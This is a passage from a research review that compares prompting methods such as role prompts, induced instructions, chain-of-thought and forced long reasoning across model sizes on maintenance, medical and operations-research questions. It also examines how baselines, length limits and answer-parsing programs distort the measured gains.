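The mathematician prompt scored below standard CoT on all three models, and the physician prompt scored above it. The position of the role sentence mattered more than the role. GPT-4.1 nano scored 78.0% when the physician sentence came before the question and 52.4% when it came after. With 254 questions, some of these differences are due to chance, but a 26-point gap is too large for that. Since the role was the same in both positions, the gap has nothing to do with medical knowledge.

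The researchers also tried deliberately unsuitable roles. GPT-4o mini solved 79.5% of the algebra problems as a politician, slightly more than in any of the eight expert roles. It solved only 20.1% as a poet, the same as random guessing would give, so those replies may have been in a form the program could not read.

In a further test, replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the scores of all six models on each of three benchmarks. The test started with each model's highest-scoring role prompt, so almost any change of wording was likely to lower the score. Still, the drops were usually larger than those from replacing "expert" with "top". Wording can evidently make a model do worse, even if a flattering title does not reliably improve its score.

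### Instructions drawn from unanswered questions

Prompts with more content have performed better. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a model writes its own instructions from three sample questions of the same kind, without knowing the answers. It first describes how it would approach each question, then combines these descriptions into one general instruction, which goes in front of every later question. For putting words in alphabetical order, the instruction might be to compare the first letters, move on to the second letters if there is a tie, and check the finished list.

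The main test used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The baseline was zero-shot CoT with a short description of the task. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 had these accuracies, in per cent:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 62.0 | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| Instruction written straight from the questions | 59.5 | 86.0 | 89.3 |
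| Strategies first, then the instruction | 65.3 | 89.0 | 88.5 |

All three model sizes improved with the full method. The 70B model gained the most, 6.9 points, and matched the 405B model with both using it. The 8B model gained 3.3 points, but its gap to the 70B model widened from 20.1 to 23.7 points. Mid-sized models also gained the most on the maintenance questions.

Small models have trouble writing good instructions. When the 8B model skipped the strategies and wrote an instruction straight from the questions, it scored below ordinary CoT, while the larger models improved. Giving the 8B model five sample questions instead of three lowered its accuracy from 65.3% to 61.7%, but raised the 70B model's from 89.0% to 90.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that some models cannot condense that much material into an instruction. Several small models also misunderstood an object-counting task and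 sorted the objects into categories instead of counting them.

Results varied somewhat between sets of tasks. On 24 tasks from OpenAI's Evals collection, the 8B model gained 3.6 points, the 70B model 3.0 and the 405B model 0.3, narrowing the gap between the smallest and largest from 27.8 points to 24.5. On a code-breaking task, the 8B model stayed near zero while the 70B model rose from 30.4% to 50.2%. Across all models and the three sets, the method beat zero-shot CoT in 50 of 60 comparisons and lost in seven.

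These wins are stronger evidence than the two-thirds figure for role prompts, because Chen and colleagues used three sample questions throughout and did not pick the best of several versions for each model. Some gains also came on tasks that rely more on knowledge than on logic, such as judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, but these tasks require far less than specialist knowledge.

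### Rules drawn from solved examples

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StrategyBench*, tested a more literal form of induction. A Qwen3 model read three solved examples of a task and wrote down a general rule, and then a model used the rule to answer new questions. In the main experiment, the 8B version wrote the rules and the 4B version applied them. The scores on BBH were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
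| Solved examples, direct answer | 11.6% |
| Induced rule | 15.3% |
| Solved examples with CoT | 21.4% |
| Induced rule with CoT | 37.8% |

The rule alone helped less than step-by-step reasoning, but the two together scored 16 points higher than CoT alone. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the rule provides an approach to the task and the written steps apply it to the particular question. On numerical tasks, the rule without written steps scored only 15.9%, less than half the score of direct answers with the examples, since a rule for a calculation is of little use to a model without room to carry it out.

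The absolute scores are strangely low. Llama 3.1 8B reached 62.0% on Chen and colleagues' version of these tasks, using CoT without any solved examples. Differences in tasks and models may explain part of the gap, but strict scoring could also have rejected correct answers for being in the wrong format. If so, some of the gain may have come from rules about answer format.

In this study, having a larger model write a rule once for a small model to apply many times made little difference to accuracy. When the 4B model applied the rules without CoT, it scored 18.5% with rules from the 1.7B model and 20.8% with rules from the 14B model. The 1.7B model scored 14.5% with its own rules and 13.2% with those from the 14B model. Using more examples helped more, with accuracy rising from 20.9% with three examples to 25.5% with 30.

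In these tests, induced rules and instructions have therefore helped more than role labels, provided that the model also reasons step by step. However, the tasks suit the method, because Tan and colleagues favoured tasks with a clear rule and filtered out those that depend heavily on outside knowledge, as most domain QA questions do.

### Stating a rule can lower accuracy

In biology and chemistry, writing out a rule made strong models less accurate. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, gave three commercial models seven kinds of problem, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The models either answered directly or first stated the rule behind the examples and then applied it. The average scores out of 100 were:

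| | Direct answer | Rule stated first | Best of several rules, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 |

Stating a rule lowered all three models' scores by between four and six points. In the last column, the model proposed five rules, tested them on the examples and revised the best one up to three times. Two models regained the lost points this way, but they scored no more than a point above their direct scores and used far more computation. The chemistry tasks had only about 30 questions each, so the results for single tasks are rough, but the averages of all three models moved in the same direction.

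The results probably differ from Strategy-Induct's because the rules are of a different kind. An instruction for sorting words describes a procedure the model already knows, and writing it down helps the model follow it. In the science problems, the model had to discover an unfamiliar rule from a few cases, and a wrong rule led to wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues also found that what looks like induction can be memory. In one task, the models were given stretches of DNA with the proteins they code for, and had to reconstruct the table that translates one into the other. GPT-4.1 recalled most of the real genetic code, which appears in biology textbooks, instead of working it out. It scored 81.8% with the real code and 12.7% when the researchers assigned the translations at random.

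Maintenance questions such as the one about the blocked fuel filter pose a similar problem. When the correct answer is a specific entry in an ISO table, a sensible rule based on other engine faults can point to the wrong sensor. The model must either have memorized the entry or find it in the prompt.

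## Do the gains carry over to medicine and operations research?

Tests in medicine and operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and production, help check whether the maintenance results apply to other fields. In the main tests, CoT lowered the accuracy of small models more often than it raised it, and it did not help them catch up with larger ones. Making a model reason for longer than it normally would worked better in medicine, though a 27B model gained the most.

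### Five medical models and four prompts

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula tested Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 1B, 4B and 27B parameters. They also tested MedGemma, versions of the 4B and 27B models that Google had trained further on medical material.

The questions came from three sets. The first, MIRAGE, combines 7,663 questions from five medical benchmarks, and more than half of them come from MedMCQA, which is based on Indian medical entrance exams. The second was PubMedQA, tested with and without the study abstracts. The third had 655 questions from Israeli specialist exams held in 2022, which the models are less likely to have seen in training.

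Three of the prompting methods were direct prompting, CoT and self-consistency with five replies. The fourth, "prompt-chaining for continuous reflection", forces a model to reason for a minimum length, which ranged from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The model first gets the ordinary CoT prompt, and if its reasoning is too short, a program sends back the question and everything written so far, with an instruction to check the logic and consider diagnoses it may have overlooked. This repeats until the reasoning is long enough.

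The accuracies on MIRAGE, in per cent and with a margin of 1.2 points either way, were:

| | Direct | CoT | Self-consistency | Forced, 128 tokens | Forced, 512 | Forced, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 49.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
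| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 75.1 | 80.1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Gemma 1B's score by 6.9 points and Gemma 4B's by 3.9, while the two 27B models gained 3.1 and 1.8. No prompt raised either 4B model even to the 55.3% that Gemma 27B reached with direct prompting.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that small models cannot reason coherently enough to benefit from CoT. But in their own results, Gemma 1B scored 37.1% with the 128-token minimum and only 27.7% with CoT. The model wrote about 150 tokens per round, so the minimum should have required little more than an ordinary CoT reply. Unreadable answers made up at most about 2% of replies, too few to explain the difference. Part of the loss may therefore come from some feature of the single CoT replies other than step-by-step reasoning.

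### Longer reasoning without extra information

Raising the minimum from 128 to 1,024 tokens took MedGemma 27B from 58.1% to 80.1% on MIRAGE, 20 points above its direct score. Gemma 1B also gained, and at 46.2% it overtook Gemma 4B with direct prompting. The 4B models levelled off at around 50%. The like-for-like gaps, in points, changed as follows:

| | Direct | CoT | Self-consistency | Forced, 1,024 tokens |
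|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4B minus 1B | 9.5 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma, 27B minus 4B | 11.2 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| MedGemma, 27B minus 4B | 12.7 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 29.5 |

Longer reasoning nearly closed the gap between the 1B and 4B models but widened the gap between the 4B and 27B models, probably because the 27B models had stored more medical facts, which longer reasoning helped them retrieve.

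Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also compare MedGemma 27B's 80.1% with the 73.4% an earlier study reported for GPT-4 on MIRAGE. We can learn little about the effect of size from that comparison, because GPT-4 was not made to reason for longer and OpenAI has not published its size. The method is also slow, since each round can start only after the previous one finishes. The researchers estimate that MedGemma 27B takes about 52 seconds per answer this way, against 9 seconds with self-consistency, which can produce its five replies at the same time and reached 76.9%.

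On the Israeli exam, Gemma 4B did match Gemma 27B when both had to reason for at least 512 tokens. They scored 52.5% and 53.9%, a difference well within the margin of error, whereas Gemma 4B trailed by 12.4 points with direct prompting and by 19.6 with CoT. But the same 512-token minimum left a gap of 12.5 points on MIRAGE, which has nearly twelve times as many questions.

Among the medically trained models, the smaller one did not match the larger one either. MedGemma 4B never exceeded 43.2% on the exam, while MedGemma 27B reached 60.3%, the best score of any model but below the 65% that doctors need to pass. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula hypothesize that medical training made the 4B model too confident in standard answers.

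### When the prompt contains the evidence

The largest loss from CoT in the study was on PubMedQA without the abstracts, where Gemma 1B fell from 40.2% to 18.0%. Random guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe" would score 33.3%, so the model must have favoured a wrong option. Gemma 27B scored only 21.2% even with direct prompting. The models may often have answered "maybe" because they had not seen the abstracts. If so, CoT made the 1B model more cautious, but not necessarily worse at reasoning about medicine.

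With the abstract in the prompt, accuracy was much higher (in per cent, with a margin of 2.9 points):

| | Direct | CoT | Self-consistency | Best forced score | Forced, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 58.5 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 67.3 (128 tokens) | 59.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 60.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 76.0 (128) | 65.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.1 | 56.2 | 74.3 | 76.5 (256) | 63.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 60.0 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 72.2 (256) | 61.3 |
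| MedGemma 27B | 74.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.1 (128) | 70.1 |

A little reasoning helped most models, but with 1,024 tokens of reasoning, every model scored 7 to 13 points below its best result. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula call this "overthinking", where the model finds the right answer in the abstract but switches to a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

With the abstract, MedGemma 4B changed 13.2% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. MedGemma 27B did so with only 1.8% on MIRAGE, but the two results differ in question type as well as model size. The request to look for overlooked diagnoses may also have led the model to change its answers. The same request raised accuracy when there was no abstract, so the wording can't be the only cause, but the researchers did not test other wordings.

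Self-consistency avoided most of this loss because its five replies are independent, so one bad chain of reasoning cannot affect the others. The level of agreement among the replies also indicates how doubtful an answer is. On the study's four-option questions, all five replies agreed for 15.3% of the questions the model got right and only 0.7% of those it got wrong.

### The equivalence points

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula list six main equivalence points, their term for matches within the margin of error:

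| Reference set-up | Equivalent set-up | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B, direct: 59.9% | Gemma 27B, forced 256 tokens: 63.8% | Same size, only one model reasons |
| MedGemma 27B, self-consistency: 76.9% | MedGemma 27B, forced 512 tokens: 75.1% | Same model |
| MedGemma 27B, CoT, with abstract: 77.4% | Gemma 4B, self-consistency, with abstract: 70.1% | Both models reason |
| MedGemma 27B, CoT, with abstract: 77.4% | MedGemma 4B, forced 256 tokens, with abstract: 76.5% | Each model at its best prompt |
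| MedGemma 27B, CoT, with abstract: 77.4% | Gemma 4B, forced 128 tokens, with abstract: 76.0% | Each model at its best prompt |
| Gemma 27B, direct, with abstract: 60.0% | Gemma 1B, forced 128 tokens, with abstract: 67.3% | Crossed |

Two of these have nothing to do with size, because both set-ups use a 27B model. Gemma 4B's 70.1% is 7.3 points below the reference, which is outside the study's 2.9-point margin for a match. The 1B model beats Gemma 27B only because the larger model answers directly. With its best prompt, Gemma 27B scores 72.2% and leads by about five points. In a second comparison where the two models use different prompts, Gemma 4B with forced reasoning (76.0%) narrowly beats MedGemma 27B with direct prompting (74.7%).

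The remaining two matches, at 76.5% and 76.0%, are sound because each model uses its best prompt. But prompting did not close a gap in either case, because the models were already nearly level when given the abstract and prompted directly. Gemma 4B and 27B scored 60.3% and 60.0%, and the two MedGemma models were 1.6 points apart. The abstract supplied knowledge that the smaller models would otherwise have lacked.

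The savings also depend on whether the cost of medical training is counted. The researchers put the cost of Gemma 4B with forced reasoning at about a twelfth of MedGemma 27B's. Most of that difference is a charge of $0.0013 per question for MedGemma's medical training, spread over an assumed 20 million questions a year. Google has already trained and released MedGemma, so a hospital that downloads it does not pay for the training. Without the charge, the two set-ups would cost about the same.

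### A threshold near 8B?

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula assume that CoT starts to help at about 8B, but they tested no model between 4B and 27B. If the effect of CoT on MIRAGE changes steadily with the logarithm of model size, it crosses zero at about 12B for Gemma and 6B for MedGemma. The 8B figure is therefore a rough interpolation for one family of models. It also doesn't fit well with the maintenance results, in which Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.7 points from CoT.

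### 750 answers spoiled, 512 rescued

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* looks more closely at individual answers. The researchers gave MedGemma 4B 4,183 MedMCQA questions, which also form the largest part of MIRAGE. It scored 47.6% with direct prompting and 41.9% with CoT. The answers compare as follows:

| | CoT right | CoT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 1,511 | 750 |
| Direct wrong | 512 | 1,410 |

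CoT corrected 512 answers but made 750 others wrong, a third of those the model had got right without it. It therefore changed far more answers than the net loss of 238.

One of the spoiled answers concerned poisoning with organophosphates, chemicals used in pesticides. The model correctly identified the poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Another question was about which drug treats an acute attack of gout. The model stated that colchicine works for acute attacks, went on to discuss side effects, and then chose allopurinol, which doctors use for long-term prevention.

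Worked examples lowered accuracy more. With three solved questions in the prompt and no reasoning, accuracy fell to 35.7%. The model chose option A for 76% of the questions, although A was correct for only 32%. Adding reasoning to the examples raised accuracy to 40.8%, still below the accuracy with the plain direct prompt.

### Did the length limit inflate the loss?

The researchers cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which they considered enough for CoT. Other models needed more on the same benchmark. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B up to 1,024 tokens, and the models' CoT replies to the 4,183 questions averaged about 520 and 360 tokens respectively. When Zhan and colleagues set the length of Qwen's reasoning, accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words, which is usually more than 256 tokens.

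The scoring program took the first valid letter it found, so it could score a reply that had no conclusion. In one published example, a baby has a white, curd-like patch in the mouth, and the correct diagnosis is candidiasis, option D. Following the prompt to analyse each option, the model began with "A) Tuberculosis" and argued against it. It reached the length limit while still discussing option B, and the program recorded A as the answer.

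The program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of CoT replies, which the researchers argue is too few to explain the loss. But that figure leaves out replies like this one, in which the program found a letter that was not the model's conclusion. This kind of error would also raise the share of A answers, which rose from 45.9% to 52.3% with CoT.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's results provide a rough check. They used another model to judge the full answer and found that CoT lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy on MIRAGE by only 0.6 points. Both studies can be right only if CoT raised accuracy by five or six points on the other MIRAGE questions. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that the length limit inflated the 5.7-point loss in the other study. That study does not report how many replies reached the limit, so the size of the limit's effect is unknown.

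### Reading the answer from option probabilities

Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to the answer options avoids cut-off replies, because the model doesn't write a reply. The researchers also scored MedGemma this way, as in one of the maintenance tests, and took the most likely letter as its answer. This raised the 4B model's accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8%, higher than with any prompt in the study. MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% on a sample of 1,000 questions.

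The 12.7-point gap matters because written answers had suggested that size did not help. On PubMedQA with the full abstract, the 4B model scored 45.8% and the 27B model 38.2%. The researchers conclude that the larger model contained more knowledge but its written answers did not reflect it. However, the two results come from different benchmarks, and the researchers did not test the 27B model with a direct prompt on MedMCQA, so they can't show how much of its knowledge was missing from its written answers there.

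The low PubMedQA scores are doubtful too. With the same models and benchmark, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula measured 73.1% for the 4B model and 74.7% for the 27B. On MIRAGE, they found a gap of 12.7 points between the models both with direct prompting and with option probabilities. The larger model therefore probably has a substantial lead on such questions, and the 4B model's apparent advantage probably came from how the researchers collected the answers.

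### Changing the order of the options

The study also found that moving every answer option one place along cut MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%. Across four kinds of reordering, the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that it often follows an option's position instead of its content.

Another of their experiments contradicts this. They gave the model 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders, and converted each letter back to the original option before scoring. Accuracy averaged 45.1% and varied little between the orders. If they left out that conversion in the first experiment, they would have marked correct answers wrong whenever the right option had moved. This would also explain why accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, and why it stayed at exactly 47.6% when only the wrong options changed places.

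In the second experiment, the model's answers to the same question agreed 70% of the time on average. This more credible measure still shows that the answers depended considerably on order. Taking the most common answer across the four orders raised accuracy to 49.0%.

### Other evidence from medicine

CoT had already helped little on medical questions in much larger models. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-PaLM, a 540B Google model, on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Adding reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt did not improve accuracy on any of the three datasets. Self-consistency with 11 replies raised accuracy by more than seven points on MedQA but lowered it on PubMedQA. Liévin and colleagues had similar results with a 175B model, so the weak gains are not limited to small models.

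The broadest evidence concerns text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct prompting with CoT on 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. CoT lowered the average scores of 82 models, including GPT-4o by 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6. The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points. Weaker models lost more than stronger ones, so CoT usually widened the gap between them.

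Unlike domain QA, many of these tasks require the model to extract or classify information already in the text, which leaves less for reasoning to contribute. Some also require a strict output format. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid CoT response more than 90% of the time, which suggests that other models often failed to do so. Part of the loss in weak models may therefore come from badly formatted answers.

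Results on exam questions are more favourable. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on three medical benchmarks, and most of them improved with CoT. The effects were larger on MedQA, where questions about patients often require the model to combine several facts, than on MedMCQA, where many questions require only one. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports gains of about 2% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly on clinical questions, but negligible gains for two smaller models, so CoT again helped the larger models more.

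### Questions from operations research

Operations research (OR) should suit step-by-step reasoning better, because its problems have a mathematical structure. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning in the Operations Research Domain with ORQA* (Mostajabdaveh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 1,513 four-option questions written by OR specialists. Each describes a planning problem in everyday language and asks about the mathematical model needed to solve it.

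In one example, a broadcaster has to choose which shows to air to maximize total ratings, and it may leave some out. The question asks what the decision is, and the correct option is whether to broadcast each show. One wrong option is the order of the shows, which is tempting because the problem also involves scheduling. The model has to work out what the mathematics would need to represent, but it does not have to calculate anything.

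Mostajabdaveh and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 1,468 of the questions. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Direct | Direct, 1 example | Direct, 3 examples | CoT | CoT, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 56.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.2 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.3 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 69.5 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.9 | 43.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 | 31.3 |
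| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

Without examples in the prompt, CoT lowered accuracy for 11 of the 14 models tested with both CoT and direct prompting, and raised it for two. Most of the losses were small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general gain. The gap between the 8B and 405B Llama models was 13.5 points with direct prompting and 13.2 with CoT. Even with CoT, the 8B model scored 14 points below the 70B model with direct prompting.

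Examples without reasoning helped all three Llama 3.1 models, and the largest gained the most. With one example that included reasoning, however, the 405B model fell to 36.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A fault in how the prompt combined the example, the reasoning and the final question is a more likely cause than a real loss of ability, especially since Mistral 7B was unaffected.

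Other wordings did not help either. On the 70B model, five CoT triggers averaged between 64.8% and 68.9%. Two that mentioned an operations research expert scored about the same as the standard one, and one that asked for inductive reasoning scored 67.4%. A majority vote across all five reached 69.6%, still slightly below the direct score.

The researchers found that models' written reasoning sometimes rejected every option, accepted more than one or invented new ones, although the prompt said that exactly one was correct. Operations research specialists also checked the reasoning of Llama 2 13B on 45 questions. The model wrote about eight steps per question, and 68% of the steps were correct on average. Only 16% of its replies had no faulty step, but 36% reached the right answer, so the answer did not always depend on the reasoning.

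These models are now old. In *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex a file of instructions for this benchmark. It scored 90.6% on a small test sample, and 93.8% after an automatic search for better instructions. These percentages are consistent with 29 and 30 correct answers out of 32, so the improvement may come from a single question. The model still scored about the same as the human expert in the original study, who got 93% of 100 questions right.

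Reasoning methods designed for operations research can help more with a different task, writing the complete mathematical model. *ORThought* (2025) presents such a method for logistics problems and reports that it largely evened out the differences between DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 Nano when all three used it. Within the Qwen3 family, however, success still rose with model size from 1.7B to 32B, most steeply up to 4B.

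### Why did CoT help in maintenance but not here?

Two of the Llama models took both the maintenance and the operations research tests, with similar CoT triggers:

| Gain from CoT, in points | Maintenance | Operations research |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.7 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +4.3 | −2.8 |

The difference between the fields is too large to be chance. The questions may explain part of it, but the direct prompts also differed. The maintenance prompt left open how many options were correct. In the operations research test, every prompt ended with "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is (", which almost forced the model to give one letter. If part of the maintenance gain came from reasoning that led models to settle on one option, a similar gain was not available in operations research.

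Missing knowledge is the best-supported reason CoT did not close the gaps between models. On medical questions, the gap between the 4B and 27B models almost disappeared when the abstract was in the prompt, and widened when the models had to reason from memory. In operations research, models did worst on questions that required knowledge of the field or of how to build a mathematical model. But missing knowledge is not the only reason, because the specialists who checked Llama 2 13B's reasoning found more steps with faulty logic than with missing knowledge.

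Long reasoning can also overturn a correct first answer, as in the organophosphate case. Wu and colleagues found that losses from CoT grew with the length of the reasoning, even when they compared both prompts on the same questions. But MedGemma 27B gained 20 points from long reasoning on MIRAGE, so length is not harmful in itself. The risk seems greatest when the first answer is likely to be right, for example because the prompt contains the evidence.

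Specialist training may make a reasoning prompt less useful. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that prompts for models trained on operations research mainly reproduce the answer format from the training data. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) warns that CoT can conflict with such formats. This could explain why MedGemma 4B lost 17 points from CoT on PubMedQA with the abstract, while the general-purpose Gemma 4B gained four. But Gemma lost more than MedGemma on MIRAGE, and the models in the operations research test had no special training in that field, so specialist training can explain only some of the losses.

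## How much of a measured gain comes from the way the test was run?

Differences between the direct prompts may partly explain why CoT helped the Llama models in maintenance but not in operations research. Testers can also change a measured gain by wording the direct prompt differently, misreading some replies or cutting them off too soon. These effects can be larger than most of the gains researchers have reported on specialist questions.

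### Reasoning in the "direct" answer

Ariel and colleagues measured how often models write out reasoning when the prompt asks only for an answer. They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35B parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard, using 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout.

Each model answered every question with CoT and under two direct-answer baselines. For the *requested baseline*, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer. For the *forced baseline*, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, only four had similarly restricted the direct answer.

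The researchers counted an answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, long answers made up 43% of a model's answers on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers about a third of the time.

On the mathematics benchmarks, about two-thirds of long answers contained reasoning, compared with at most 1% of short answers. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, while on the same questions the models scored 46.9% with CoT and 17.7% with forced answers. Many of the supposedly direct answers therefore already had much of the benefit of CoT.

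Switching from one baseline to the other reversed which of two models gained more from CoT in about one pair in five. It also changed the evidence on model size. Ariel and colleagues checked whether the gain from CoT rises with size in eight series of models, each from a single developer:

| Series in which larger models gained more | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
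| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The choice of baseline does not shift this result in a consistent direction. Across all the models, however, the requested baseline made the advantage of more accurate models look smaller. On MATH-500, each extra point of direct accuracy went with about one extra point of gain under the forced baseline and almost none under the requested one.

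### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison of sizes. Suppose the smaller model never reasons unless asked, while the larger one writes out its reasoning in 75% of its requested answers:

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Requested direct answer | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
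| CoT | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The larger model's 70% combines a score of 80% on the three-quarters of questions where it reasons with 40% on the rest (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70). CoT seems to halve the gap between the models from 40 points to 20 when compared with the requested baseline, but to double it from 10 to 20 when compared with the forced baseline. If only the smaller model uses CoT, it trails the larger model's requested answers by 10 points but beats its forced answers by 20.

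The same reasoning gives the correction that Ariel and colleagues propose:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − *w*) × gain over forced answers

For the larger model in the example, the formula gives 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. The researchers also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On MATH-500, its CoT score was 16.0 points higher than its forced-answer score, and 79% of its requested answers were long. Since the other 21% were not, the formula predicts that CoT gains 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points over requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

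On MATH-500, the correction reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406. On GSM8K the number fell only from 83 to 48, and on HotpotQA the correction did not help. HotpotQA is the closest of the four benchmarks to domain QA, although its prompts supply the passages that contain the facts. The median gain from CoT on HotpotQA was only 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines were enough to change the order of the models. Response length was also a poor sign of reasoning there, because many correct answers were long names.

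The answer in a multiple-choice test is a single letter, so length should be a better guide there. But the gains on factual questions may be just as small, so it is safer to measure both baselines in domain QA than to estimate one from the other.

The requested baseline suits an organisation that will ask its deployed model for short answers, because it includes any reasoning the model adds by itself. The forced baseline shows more clearly what written reasoning contributes, though starting a model's reply for it can also change how it answers. The choice can greatly affect crossed comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B solved 56.4% of GSM8K problems when asked for a bare answer and 34.5% when forced to give one, so the score a smaller model would have to match differs by 22 points.

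### How the scoring program finds the answer

A CoT reply may contain several option letters, so a scoring program has to decide which one is the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 3B to 7.6B parameters on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The CoT prompt asked for reasoning and then the answer's letter on the last line. The program marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. Most replies opened with a word such as "Let" and stated the answer inside a sentence, so the program marked them wrong.

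The researchers noticed the error and scored the same replies in two other ways. One program searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The other method added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model choose one of the four letters. The average accuracies were:

| | Accuracy | Apparent effect of CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Four other prompts, without CoT | 79.6% | – |
| CoT, first letter of the reply or last line | 14.2% | −65.4 points |
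| CoT, search for answer phrases | 75.5% | −4.1 points |
| CoT, model chooses a letter at the end | 80.8% | +1.2 points |

A faulty program can even make a small model appear to overtake a larger one. In the same experiment, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B had these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CoT | 70.5 | 89.7 | 19.2 |
| CoT, search for answer phrases | 75.8 | 71.0 | −4.8 |
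| CoT, model chooses a letter at the end | 78.6 | 89.6 | 11.0 |

With the better scoring method, CoT narrowed the gap between the 4B Gemma and the 7B Qwen by about eight points, because Gemma improved and Qwen stayed the same. Phrase search alone would have shown Gemma beating Qwen with CoT, because Qwen often repeated itself until it reached the 256-token limit and the program could not find its answer.

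Strict scoring can also exaggerate the gain from CoT. Ariel and colleagues asked models to put their answers in a box. When asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, a Qwen3.5 model with 125B parameters usually wrote the number without the box. Its gain from CoT was 85.4 points when only boxed answers were accepted, but 56.8 points when answers outside the box were accepted too.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning but forbid it

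Some tests use the name chain-of-thought for a prompt that doesn't allow the model to write any reasoning. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared seven open-weight models, and their original CoT prompts for multiple-choice questions told the models to output only the answer. The researchers then gave four of the models 500 ARC-Challenge questions with a different prompt, which allowed up to four short reasoning steps and required a separate final line with the letter. They also ran a second scoring program on the same replies. The average accuracies were:

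| | Main scoring | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| CoT, answer only | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| CoT, reasoning and a final line | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Few-shot CoT, answer only | 63.8% | 69.6% |
| Few-shot CoT, reasoning and a final line | 82.3% | 85.8% |

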